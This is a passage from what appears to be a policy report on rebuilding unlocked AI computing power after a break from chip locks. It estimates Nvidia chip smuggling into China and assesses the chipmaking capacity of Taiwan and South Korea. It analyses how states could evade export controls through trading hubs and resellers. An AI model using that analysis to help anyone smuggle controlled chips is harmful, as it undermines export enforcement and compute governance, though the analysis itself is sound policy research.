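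The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It relies heavily on the work of reporters who posed as customers or interviewed traders. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Typical orders ranged from dozens of chips to a few hundred, though one was for 2,000.

For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The central values are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch assumes that these sellers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that end users arrange the rest themselves, so the total is nearly 150,000. A few very large sellers could push it much higher.

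There is evidence that such sellers exist. Allen, a technology policy analyst, wrote in congressional testimony that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks by mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of sales in three months of 2025. The sales followed an American ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. One reseller made almost $400 million of the sales, so Epoch raised its upper limit for sales per seller during the ban.

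This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods give fairly similar estimates, though each is very uncertain.

### How the estimates compare

Epoch averaged the two methods' simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments provide specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be below 615,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that raises the median of the averaged draws. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors. The interval is too narrow if, for example, both rely on reporters who missed the same kind of deal.

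CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. As a further check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Later estimates build on the CNAS figure, including ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which extends it to 2025.

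| H100-equivalents (median) | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is the median of a separate distribution. Epoch's computing power estimates are about 54 percent higher in each year, but its chip counts are only 24 to 30 percent higher. The rest of the difference arises because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s rather than the older A100, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

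The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Customs records are a more independent check. In Juniewicz's comparison, China recorded importing $3.2 billion more in servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded exporting to China. Prices in Epoch's case list range from about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for shipments of mostly Blackwell chips to $25,000 for H100s. At those prices, the gap would amount to between 130,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents if all the servers held AI chips.

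Some of the mismatch may not reflect smuggling. Malaysia may have recorded Hong Kong as the destination of goods that went on to the mainland, and two customs services can classify the same machine differently. The gap should not be added to the 660,000, because that could count chips missing from Malaysian data centres twice. But it supports the scale of the estimate, because a single route may have carried more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the smaller rebuilding target.

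### From scattered lots to one cluster

By quantity alone, smuggling has already supplied China with more than six times the smaller target and about two-thirds of the larger target of 1 million H100-equivalents. The low end of the interval is nearly three times the smaller target. If the uncertainty follows the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution, the true total has about a one in five chance of exceeding 1 million. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would deliver the smaller target in two and a half months and the larger in about two years.

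However, these chips are scattered. The listings CNAS found averaged 400 chips when sold as cards and 1,200 when sold in servers. Buying 100,000 chips in lots of those sizes would take about 80 to 250 purchases, and buying a million would take ten times as many. Some lots are far smaller. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth a total of $13.4 million. Those shipments would amount to fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

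Assorted chips are also hard to use for training. Training splits the work across thousands of processors that exchange results at every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Engineers can divide the work unevenly or group the chips by type, but they lose some performance. They also need matching network equipment, which smugglers may not have delivered with the servers. The large schemes have less of this problem because one supplier can provide thousands of similar machines. Running a finished model is much easier because separate small clusters can each serve their own users.

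The Chinese government could gather many of the smuggled chips. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch notes, so their owners have more reason to hide them from the US government than from the Chinese government. No source estimates how long collecting them would take. xAI needed 122 days to build its first large cluster with new, matching equipment, so six months to a year seems plausible for 100,000 H100-equivalents of used chips of mixed types. China's own factories could supply the smaller target at least as quickly, but using smuggled chips would leave the factories' output free for the larger one.

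### What another state would need

China's experience shows that a large smuggling trade can start quickly. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. If Epoch's figure for 2024 is right, the trade supplied more than the smaller target within about its first year.

Most governments could afford to copy this. At the value prosecutors gave the Supermicro servers, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch reports that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so a buyer might pay $2.7 to $3.5 billion, or ten times that for the larger target. Chinese buyers also had access to private finance. According to Farrell, the December indictment alleges that the head of a Chinese electronics company paid for servers and helped coordinate their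 shipment, so the final customers did not have to.

Intermediaries are harder to replace. Singapore and Malaysia had a fast-growing data-centre industry, close commercial ties with China and, until recently, few restrictions on buying American chips. An order for tens of thousands of processors could look like ordinary business there, but would attract attention in a country with few data centres. Oreskovic reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several customers down the chain. A state would need a trading hub with enough legitimate demand to provide such a chain of customers.

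Chinese demand was also spread over many companies, universities and resellers, so the arrest of one supplier did not stop the others. A government that urgently wanted 100,000 chips for one cluster would be a single large customer, so an informer or a failed delivery could expose much of its plan. It would also be buying after publicly rejecting distributed control, when other governments would be watching its trade, which would make secrecy less useful than before the break.

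Another state could buy from China's resellers, which would be simpler than building its own smuggling network. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several resellers that claim to supply Russia. However, China's resellers would have fewer chips to sell to other states if the Chinese government were collecting chips too.

A rich state with a cooperative trading hub could probably smuggle enough chips for the smaller target in one to three years, if it started before the break and most chips were still unlocked. The one-year estimate assumes China's 2024 pace, and the three-year estimate allows for weaker smuggling networks and closer scrutiny. The larger target looks out of reach for any state except China, which needed its enormous domestic market to get two-thirds of the way there.

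### Enforcement since the Supermicro indictment

American prosecutors brought more cases after March 2026. Within two weeks they had charged three more people over a planned shipment through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's response that those buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it. In October prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. At the Supermicro price, that sum would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or two weeks of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

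Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025 and has begun to stop some of them. In June 2026 its customs service seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another interception in October. Together the two shipments held perhaps 1,400 H100-equivalents, about as many as smugglers moved on an average day in 2025.

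New licensing rules may have more effect than seizures. On 16 November the US government announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences for advanced chips (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later. It exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, subject to reporting requirements (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Large American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in the region, while a company like Megaspeed would have to apply for a licence. Even before the announcement, banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to banking executives (cited in Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

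Nobody has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026, so we don't know how much the trade has shrunk. Epoch suggested in April that the disruption of several major networks might reduce it. But in late November, eight months after the first Supermicro indictment, WireScreen still found companies openly advertising restricted chips. The market had survived, though the advertisements don't prove that the sellers had stock.

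### When new chips carry locks

Once new chips carry locks, smugglers can supply a rebuild only with older, unlocked chips. They would have to buy these from existing owners, who would know the chips were irreplaceable.

Smugglers would still have a large stock to draw on, about 17 million H100-equivalents worldwide today. The 3 percent share that they brought to China would now be about 500,000, five times the smaller target. But five American companies own 71 percent of the stock and could hardly sell chips unnoticed, especially after a census. Everyone else owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which a smuggler would need 2 percent for the smaller target and 20 percent for the larger. The smaller target is realistic, but the larger would require buying on a scale that other governments would be unlikely to miss.

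China's smuggled chips would be among the hardest for a census to find, because their owners already conceal them from foreign inspectors. If the census missed them, China could start with up to 660,000 H100-equivalents, minus any that had failed, and the estimates that assume it has no old unlocked chips would be too pessimistic.

Chips fail fairly slowly. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart. If between half and all of the faults were permanent, a stock of chips would shrink by 4.5 to 9 percent a year and halve in 7 to 15 years. Of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 310,000 to 460,000 would still work after eight years. The safer estimate is 310,000, because failure rates may rise as chips age and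 replacement parts would become scarce.

The pool loses its value at the frontier much sooner. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a stock that matched it when the last unlocked chip left the factory would have a tenth of that site's power after just under two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation stays useful for longer, 2.7 to 3.9 years. Unlocked chips would therefore support competition at the frontier for roughly two to four years, but they could provide a fixed capability, such as training a model of 2024's size, for eight years or more.

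The pool of unlocked chips will keep growing until factories stop making them. If locks take 4 to 8 years to spread, smugglers will have that long to move chips that nobody can later switch off.

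## Taiwan

Most of the Nvidia chips smuggled to China started out in Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. TSMC could make the processors for either rebuilding target in about a week. The rest would be harder for Taiwan's government, because Taiwan gets its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), lithography machines, AI chip designs and nearly all its fuel from foreign companies. It also relies on American protection against China, which claims the island.

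### How many weeks of output a rebuild would take

TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives TSMC's targets for the end of 2026 as 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and nearly 100,000 at 2 nanometres. For the older 5-nanometre family, which the H100 needs, Epoch's figure implies about 210,000 wafers a month worldwide. Some of those wafers come from Arizona, and TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3 nanometres, so 150,000 a month is a cautious assumption for Taiwan.

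TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Partner companies could add another 50,000 to 60,000. Tom's Hardware lists 11 TSMC packaging plants, all in Taiwan.

| | Assumed capacity, wafers a month | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
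| Processors | 150,000 | 0.08 weeks (13 hours) | 0.8 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | 130,000 | 0.1 weeks (20 hours) | 1.2 weeks |

These figures measure how much of TSMC's capacity a rebuild would use. The first chips from new wafers would still take about seven months. The rebuild would also displace other customers' orders, because TSMC has no spare capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that all three were in short supply in September, and that Nvidia and Apple took most of the supply.

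A government might not need new wafers. Epoch expected Nvidia's 2026 chips to have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents a week. Since a die takes 16 weeks to become a shipped product, about 7 million H100-equivalents are unfinished or not yet shipped at any time, many of them in Taiwan. If the lock were a separate part, the plants could finish these chips without it.

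### Memory, machines and designs

Taiwan's own memory companies, such as Nanya, mainly make ordinary memory, but HBM from South Korea goes to Taiwan for packaging, so some is always there. The larger target needs 5 million stacks, which was about 3 percent of the world's supply in 2025, or 11 days' worth. If the packaging plants keep two weeks' supply in stock, they have enough for a million H100-equivalents. No public source gives their actual stock. The newest memory fits only the newest chips, so Taiwan would have to finish current designs instead of going back to the H100.

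Micron's plants in Taiwan also make HBM. If they account for half of the company's output, they could make enough for the smaller target in about two weeks and for the larger in five months. Taiwan's government could seize the plants, but Micron is based in the United States, which protects Taiwan.

TSMC's EUV machines are a weaker point. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2024), ASML can shut them down remotely, and they need regular servicing and updates. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld describes ASML teams working next to TSMC's fabs, alongside engineers from other toolmakers. If ASML withdrew its teams, TSMC could run the machines until they failed. If ASML also shut the machines down remotely, TSMC could package finished dies but could not complete wafers that still needed an EUV exposure.

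The US government has influence over the other tools. Fortune (2025) reported in September that American officials had revoked TSMC's permission to ship equipment freely to its main plant in China. That decision did not affect Taiwan, but American export controls can also cover tools in Taiwan that contain American technology. China could also interfere with the supply of parts. *TSMC wants to modify factory equipment* (Kitson, 2026) describes TSMC's efforts to make its production machines less dependent on Chinese rare earths.

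Taiwan has many skilled chip designers but no leading AI chip of its own. MediaTek helps Google with its TPUs, and firms such as Alchip and Global Unichip turn foreign customers' designs into layouts that a fab can print. TSMC holds the masks for its customers' chips, so it could physically make more of those chips without permission. Nvidia's processors run only firmware signed by Nvidia, but a government could use the signed versions that Nvidia already distributes with its drivers, though it would get no fixes for later faults.

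### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imports almost all its energy. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) gives the required reserve of natural gas as 11 days, rising to 14 by 2027. Coal reserves last about 30 days, and the legal minimum for oil is 90. Gas reserves therefore cover the fewest days, and gas generates the largest share of Taiwan's electricity. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so a blockade could interrupt production long before wafers started when it began were finished.

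Taiwan's power supply is adequate in normal times. The economics ministry says reserve capacity stayed above 6 percent throughout 2025 and exceeded 10 percent on 342 days (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*). Peak demand is roughly 41 gigawatts, so a 6 percent reserve is about 2.5 gigawatts. The smaller target needs 140 megawatts, and the larger needs 1,400 megawatts, which is more than half of the reserve on the tightest day.

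Finding a site would also be difficult. In August 2024 the state utility, Taipower, said it would stop approving data centres above 5 megawatts in Taoyuan and the areas north of it, because the north is short of power. Even the smaller target is 28 times that limit, so either cluster would probably have to go in the centre or south of the island.

The government plans to add 25 gas-fired units totalling 26 gigawatts, mainly for chipmakers and AI data centres (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*). They would increase Taiwan's reserve margin but also its dependence on gas shipments. Nuclear fuel is much easier to store than gas. On 28 November 2026, Taiwanese voters voted to end the phase-out of nuclear power. The last plant to close could restart in two years, according to Wu (2026, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*). Its two reactors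 can generate about 1,900 megawatts, enough for the larger target. But the cabinet insists on assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus first, and the vote does not oblige it to restart any reactors.

The war in the Middle East tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026. *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reported that in June, Taiwan's state oil company was waiting for the Strait of Hormuz to reopen so that gas from Qatar could reach the island again. Domestic supply was nevertheless stable in late July (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). Taiwan can evidently replace one of its main suppliers when ships can still reach its ports, but a blockade would stop the replacement shipments too.

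### Money, people and existing chips

Taiwan could afford either target. Its GDP is roughly $900 billion, and if it invested in AI at the American rate of 1.4 percent of GDP, it could pay for the smaller target in about four months and the larger in three and a half years. If TSMC supplied the state at cost, without the designer's margin, the larger target might cost less than $20 billion instead of $45 billion. TSMC alone plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026.

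Taiwan has more engineers with experience in advanced chip production than any other country. Breckenfeld argues that a new American fab could not reach full capacity within three years without Taiwanese staff. People who train frontier models are scarcer there. Taiwan's publicly funded language model, TAIDE, was built on Meta's Llama rather than trained from scratch.

No good public estimate exists of the AI computing power inside Taiwan. Customs records cover only chips that cross borders, so they miss chips both made and used in Taiwan. Planned projects suggest that the stock is small. In 2025 Foxconn and Nvidia announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 23,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than a quarter of the smaller target. Taiwan therefore has few large data centres whose power and cooling it could reuse for a rebuild.

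### Could Taipei order unlocked chips?

The government could not do it as an owner, because its National Development Fund holds about 6 percent of TSMC, while foreign investors hold more than 70 percent. It would need emergency powers. The president can issue an emergency decree, but it lapses unless the legislature approves it within ten days. The opposition Kuomintang and its coalition partner have a majority there and used it to put the nuclear question to voters. A mobilisation law also lets the government requisition private goods and facilities, but it is meant for war or a similar emergency.

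The order would also damage TSMC's business. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and it promises not to compete with those companies. North American customers provide about three quarters of its revenue. If TSMC copied Nvidia's chips for the state, every customer would have a reason to move orders to Intel or Samsung. Taiwan's government could avoid this by buying unlocked chips from Nvidia, but Nvidia would need Washington's consent.

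Whether Taiwan would rebuild therefore depends mostly on American consent. If the United States opposed the rebuild, Taiwan would risk losing chipmaking tools, customers and American protection for the sake of one or two data centres. If the United States had itself rejected distributed control, it might welcome Taiwanese production, and Taiwan would have little reason to refuse.

Taiwan's diplomatic status makes a break more likely than these costs suggest. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would probably oppose giving it a key. Taiwan's data centres could then be subject to a lock it had no vote on, even though its factories had made the chips.

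An open rebuild would also give Beijing a pretext to pressure Taiwan. SETN's *中國不動武也能封鎖台灣？*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a warning by Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that China might intercept oil and gas ships in 2028 or 2029 without using military force. He recommends more energy storage, renewable power in the south and diesel in the north. Taiwan's economics ministry is more confident. According to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026), the ministry defended the chip industry's resilience after Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's gas reserve would not last long, which supports Webster's and Gelsinger's warnings.

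### What an occupier would gain

China could also try to take TSMC's factories by force. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this would be self-defeating because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers. Its fabs need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, which the suppliers could withhold from an invader. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, an invader could seize the fabs and reach the technological frontier at once.

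A paper posted on the industry forum SemiWiki argues that nobody could pause a fab at 3 nanometres or below and then restart it. According to the paper, engineers must constantly recalibrate a fab's process, and war would disrupt power, clean air, maintenance, chemicals and staffing all at once.

After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within ten hours. But it had its own staff, intact suppliers and a working power grid, and an occupier might have none of these.

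Others think China could still gain something from seizing the fabs. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* summarises an argument by Jared McKinney, a professor at the US Air Force's war college, that China could use captured EUV machines to develop its own chipmaking. He therefore wants Taiwan to destroy the fabs before China captures them. A remote shut-off would stop the machines from printing, but Chinese engineers could still take them apart. China might also find people to run the fabs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* documents staff moving between TSMC's plants in China and leading Chinese chipmakers.

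The two sides are partly discussing different goals. Commercial production at 3 nanometres needs everything the sceptics list, but a rebuild needs few wafers and can tolerate poor yield. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used only DUV lithography, which SMIC's engineers know well. If an occupier restarted production at 10,000 wafers a month and matched SMIC's estimated output of 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, it would have enough processors for the smaller target in one month and for the larger in ten. Getting that far might take one to three years if the buildings survived and enough staff cooperated, though no source gives a figure.

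An occupier could gain more, and sooner, from seizing warehouse stocks than from seizing fabs. One week of Nvidia's output is more than four times the smaller target, and two weeks' worth of HBM would relieve China's worst shortage. Taiwan could ship these stocks abroad or destroy them more easily than it could move a fab. Once chips carry locks, finished ones would be of little use to an occupier, but memory and unfinished chips would still be useful.

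China might also benefit simply because its rivals would lose Taiwan's output. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware puts China's share of world chip capacity at 12 percent, Taiwan's at 22 percent and South Korea's at 28 percent, and expects China's share to rise to about a third if the other two stopped producing. Those figures imply 24 percent, and they cover all chips, most of them much simpler than AI processors. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep its lead in AI computing, because it would have the Arizona fabs and would stop selling chips to China.

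Chips would not necessarily decide whether China invades. A Council on Foreign Relations article points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made semiconductors, and concludes that threatening to destroy the fabs would not deter an invasion.

### What Taiwan could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, Taiwan could probably reach the smaller target, and perhaps the larger, using chips and memory already in its plants, assuming fuel ships still arrive. In a blockade, it could prioritize power for a 140-megawatt cluster, which would use less than half a percent of its electricity, but it could not keep the fabs running for long, because TSMC alone uses about a tenth of that electricity.

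Either all of the main suppliers or almost none of them would be likely to cooperate with Taiwan, depending on the US government's position. With the support of the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, Taiwan could make far more chips than it would have the electricity to run.

The estimates below are in years and assume that the break happens at the end of 2026, no old unlocked chips are left, and fuel is still arriving.

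| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and the other suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1.5 | 2–4 |
| No foreign help | 0.5–2 | 2–6 |

No source gives these ranges. In the first row, the chips would be ready in four to seven months, so most of the time is spent building the data centre. The largest American sites take up to two years, and Taiwan's tight grid could double that. In the second row, the low end assumes the plants have enough memory in stock. The high end assumes they don't, so Taiwan has to run Micron's plants without Micron or learn to make HBM itself. If ASML switched off the EUV machines, the idle fabs would free more than enough electricity for the larger cluster.

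## South Korea

South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix supply about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part that Taiwan lacks, and Samsung also fabricates advanced processors. South Korea therefore looks closest among the middle powers (the states below the United States and China) to making a complete AI chip at home. It has already made one in small numbers, the Rebel-Quad, which the Korean company Rebellions designed. Samsung makes the chip's processor dies and memory and packages them together. It is less certain whether Korea could make such chips by the hundred thousand, and whether anyone could train a frontier model on them.

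### Memory for tens of millions of chips

SK hynix earned 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to figures collected in Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Samsung is catching up because its HBM4, the newest generation, was the first to pass customers' tests. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that a fault in synchronising signals delayed SK hynix's mass production to the third quarter.

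Samsung may since have taken the lead. The brokerage Bernstein used regional export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). If Micron kept its 18 percent, these estimates would put Samsung's share at about 44 percent. Samsung said only that its HBM share had caught up with its share of all DRAM (the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built), which is about 38 percent. Only the two companies' combined output matters for a national rebuild, whichever of them leads.

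*三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) cites an industry estimate that Samsung starts about 180,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 and will start 250,000 in 2027. On the assumptions used for Micron in the American case, the memory for 100,000 H100s takes about 15,000 wafers, so Samsung alone could equip 1.2 million H100s a month at the 2026 rate, or 14 million a year. The bank UBS expects SK hynix to ship 48 percent of all HBM in 2026, measured by capacity, and Samsung and Micron share the rest, so SK hynix makes at least as much as Samsung. Together the two Korean companies could equip at least 28 million H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, they could make the memory for the smaller target of 100,000 in a little over a day and for the larger target of 1 million in about 13 days.

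Calculating from gigabytes gives a higher figure for 2027. *Google's HBM Demand Rivaling NVIDIA's* (Song, 2026) reports forecast demand of 48.6 billion gigabits, or about 6.1 billion gigabytes. UBS expects Samsung to supply 41 percent of HBM that year and SK hynix 39 percent. At 80 gigabytes per H100, their combined 80 percent would equip about 60 million H100s. Growth explains part of the difference, but newer memory dies also hold more data, and a larger share of them work. The 2026 estimate assumes that half the dies end up in working stacks, whereas *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80% as production race with SK Hynix* (Wang, 2026) reports a yield close to 80 percent.

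### Samsung's processors

Samsung (2025) planned to ramp up mass production on its newest process, at 2 nanometres, in the last quarter of 2025. S&P Global (2026) expected a second generation of the process, for phone chips, in the second half of 2026. Samsung does not publish its yield, but press reports from around the end of 2025 put it at 50 to 60 percent for phone processors, which are small. If 55 percent of 140-square-millimetre dies work, the defect formula used for SMIC gives a yield of only 3 percent for 800-square-millimetre dies.

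Yield problems also hold back customers. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025 and is talking to Broadcom, according to *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026). *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) describes unfinished negotiations with the phone-chip designer Qualcomm. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC's lines are full (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Samsung's largest signed contract, with Tesla, is tied to its Texas fab.

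A rebuild would do better to use Samsung's more mature 4-nanometre process, but Samsung also uses that line to make the base dies of its HBM4 memory stacks. These dies took up 50 to 60 percent of the line's capacity in August, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026).

This share allows a rough estimate of the line's size. About 40 percent of Samsung's HBM in 2026 is HBM4. If each HBM4 memory wafer provides 20 to 30 stacks, Samsung needs 1.4 to 2.2 million base dies a month, which would take 4,000 to 6,000 foundry wafers. The whole line would then handle roughly 7,000 to 11,000 wafers a month.

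The Rebel-Quad has four dies of about 320 square millimetres each. If 65 percent of the dies work, a wafer provides about 30 chips. The smaller target would then take about 3,300 wafers, or around two weeks of the line's capacity, and the larger would take three to five months. Samsung could use the whole line for processors if it returned to HBM3E, the previous generation, whose base dies come from memory fabs. SK hynix would also have to return to HBM3E if Taiwan stopped cooperating, because TSMC makes its HBM4 base dies.

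### Korean AI chips

Rebellions and FuriosaAI are the best-known Korean designers of data-centre AI chips. Only Rebellions has its main chip made in Korea.

| | Rebellions Rebel-Quad | FuriosaAI RNGD | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 5 nm | TSMC, 5 nm family |
| Memory | 144 GB HBM3E | 48 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Peak 8-bit speed | about 1 H100 | 0.26 H100 | 1 H100 |
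| Maximum power | 600 W | 180 W | 700 W |

On paper, the Rebel-Quad matches the four-year-old H100. Both Korean chips are designed to run finished models, and neither company has shown that it can train a frontier model on thousands of them. A state that already had a good model could run it on these chips immediately. Training a new one would require better networking and software, which might take another year or two.

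Production volumes are tiny so far. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced chips from TSMC in January 2026, with the combined computing power of about 1,000 H100s. Rebellions earned only about 10 billion won ($7 million) in revenue in 2024, mostly before the Rebel-Quad existed. If its older cards sold for $5,000 each, that revenue would represent at most 1,400 cards. No reliable count of Rebel-Quad shipments is public.

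### Packaging without Taiwan

Samsung can join processors to HBM without Taiwan, but it has not shown that it can do so at TSMC's scale. Its method, I-Cube, uses a silicon interposer, as TSMC's CoWoS does. Samsung has used I-Cube for Rebellions and for the Chinese company Baidu. Most Korean HBM still goes abroad for this step. Malaysia alone received 22 percent of Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to Bernstein.

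Samsung has not published I-Cube's capacity. A line handling 1,000 packaging wafers a month would take nearly four months to meet the smaller target and three years to meet the larger, so Korea would have to expand for the larger one. It is well placed to expand. Samsung and SK hynix stack HBM millions of times a month, which requires some of the same skills, such as drilling vertical connections through silicon and bonding thin dies. Interposers need only old, coarse processes. Amkor has a large plant in Incheon that does similar packaging, which the government could take over in an emergency. One to two years seems reasonable for a line of 5,000 wafers a month, given that TSMC expanded fivefold in two years.

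### Chips and data centres already in Korea

When Nvidia announced its Korean sales plan in October 2025, officials said the country had about 65,000 advanced AI chips. If most were of the H100's generation, their combined computing power was somewhat below the smaller target. The plan would add more than 260,000 chips by 2030, with 50,000 for the government, about the same for each of Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. If all the new chips were Blackwells, they would equal about 600,000 H100s in computing power. Korea's quickest way to rebuild would be to use chips that arrive before locks become standard.

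The government bought about 13,000 chips in 2025 and placed them with cloud companies. Its national AI computing centre, in Haenam in the far south-west, is at an earlier stage. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders. A consortium led by Samsung SDS then proposed a centre with 15,000 chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030.

South Korea's largest projects are still only plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, and warns that projects of this size may not go ahead as planned. The site that SK Group and Amazon began building in Ulsan in 2025 is a more realistic guide to what the country could build. They aim to have 41 megawatts there by late 2027 and 103 by early 2029, which is still less than the 140 megawatts needed for the smaller target.

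### Power, money and people

Korea has enough electricity for either target. When demand reached a record of about 97 gigawatts in August 2024, the country still had some 8 gigawatts in reserve, and the larger target needs 1.4. Nuclear plants generate about a third of the supply and can store fuel for more than a year, so a blockade would threaten Korea more slowly than Taiwan. The obstacle is the grid, because transmission lines into the Seoul region are congested and, since 2024, any new user above 10 megawatts has had to pass a grid assessment. A large cluster would probably have to go near the power stations on the south or east coast.

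Money would not constrain South Korea. SK hynix had revenue of more than 100 trillion won ($75 billion) and an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). Its operating profit that quarter, about $60 billion, would pay for the larger target with $15 billion left over. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won ($58 billion) in its chip business this year.

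South Korea also has experienced engineers in both chipmaking and AI training. Samsung's engineers have used EUV lithography in production since about 2019, and SK Telecom has trained a 519-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Except for Taiwan's fab engineers, no other middle power has teams as large or with as much relevant experience.

### What would run out first

If every foreign supplier left, photoresist from Japan would probably run short first. Fabs typically hold one to three months' supply, and photoresist expires after about six months. Korea has some protection because the domestic firm Dongjin Semichem began supplying Samsung with EUV photoresist after Japan restricted exports in 2019. A rebuild would also need so little photoresist that one month's normal stock could cover it if Samsung stopped other production.

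Helium, which cools wafers during manufacturing, leaks and evaporates within weeks. Korea got nearly two thirds of its helium from Qatar in 2025. The war in the Middle East interrupted Qatari shipments in 2026, yet Samsung's memory lines ran at 100 percent of capacity from January to September, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Samsung evidently found other sellers or recycled more, but a boycott would leave only recycling.

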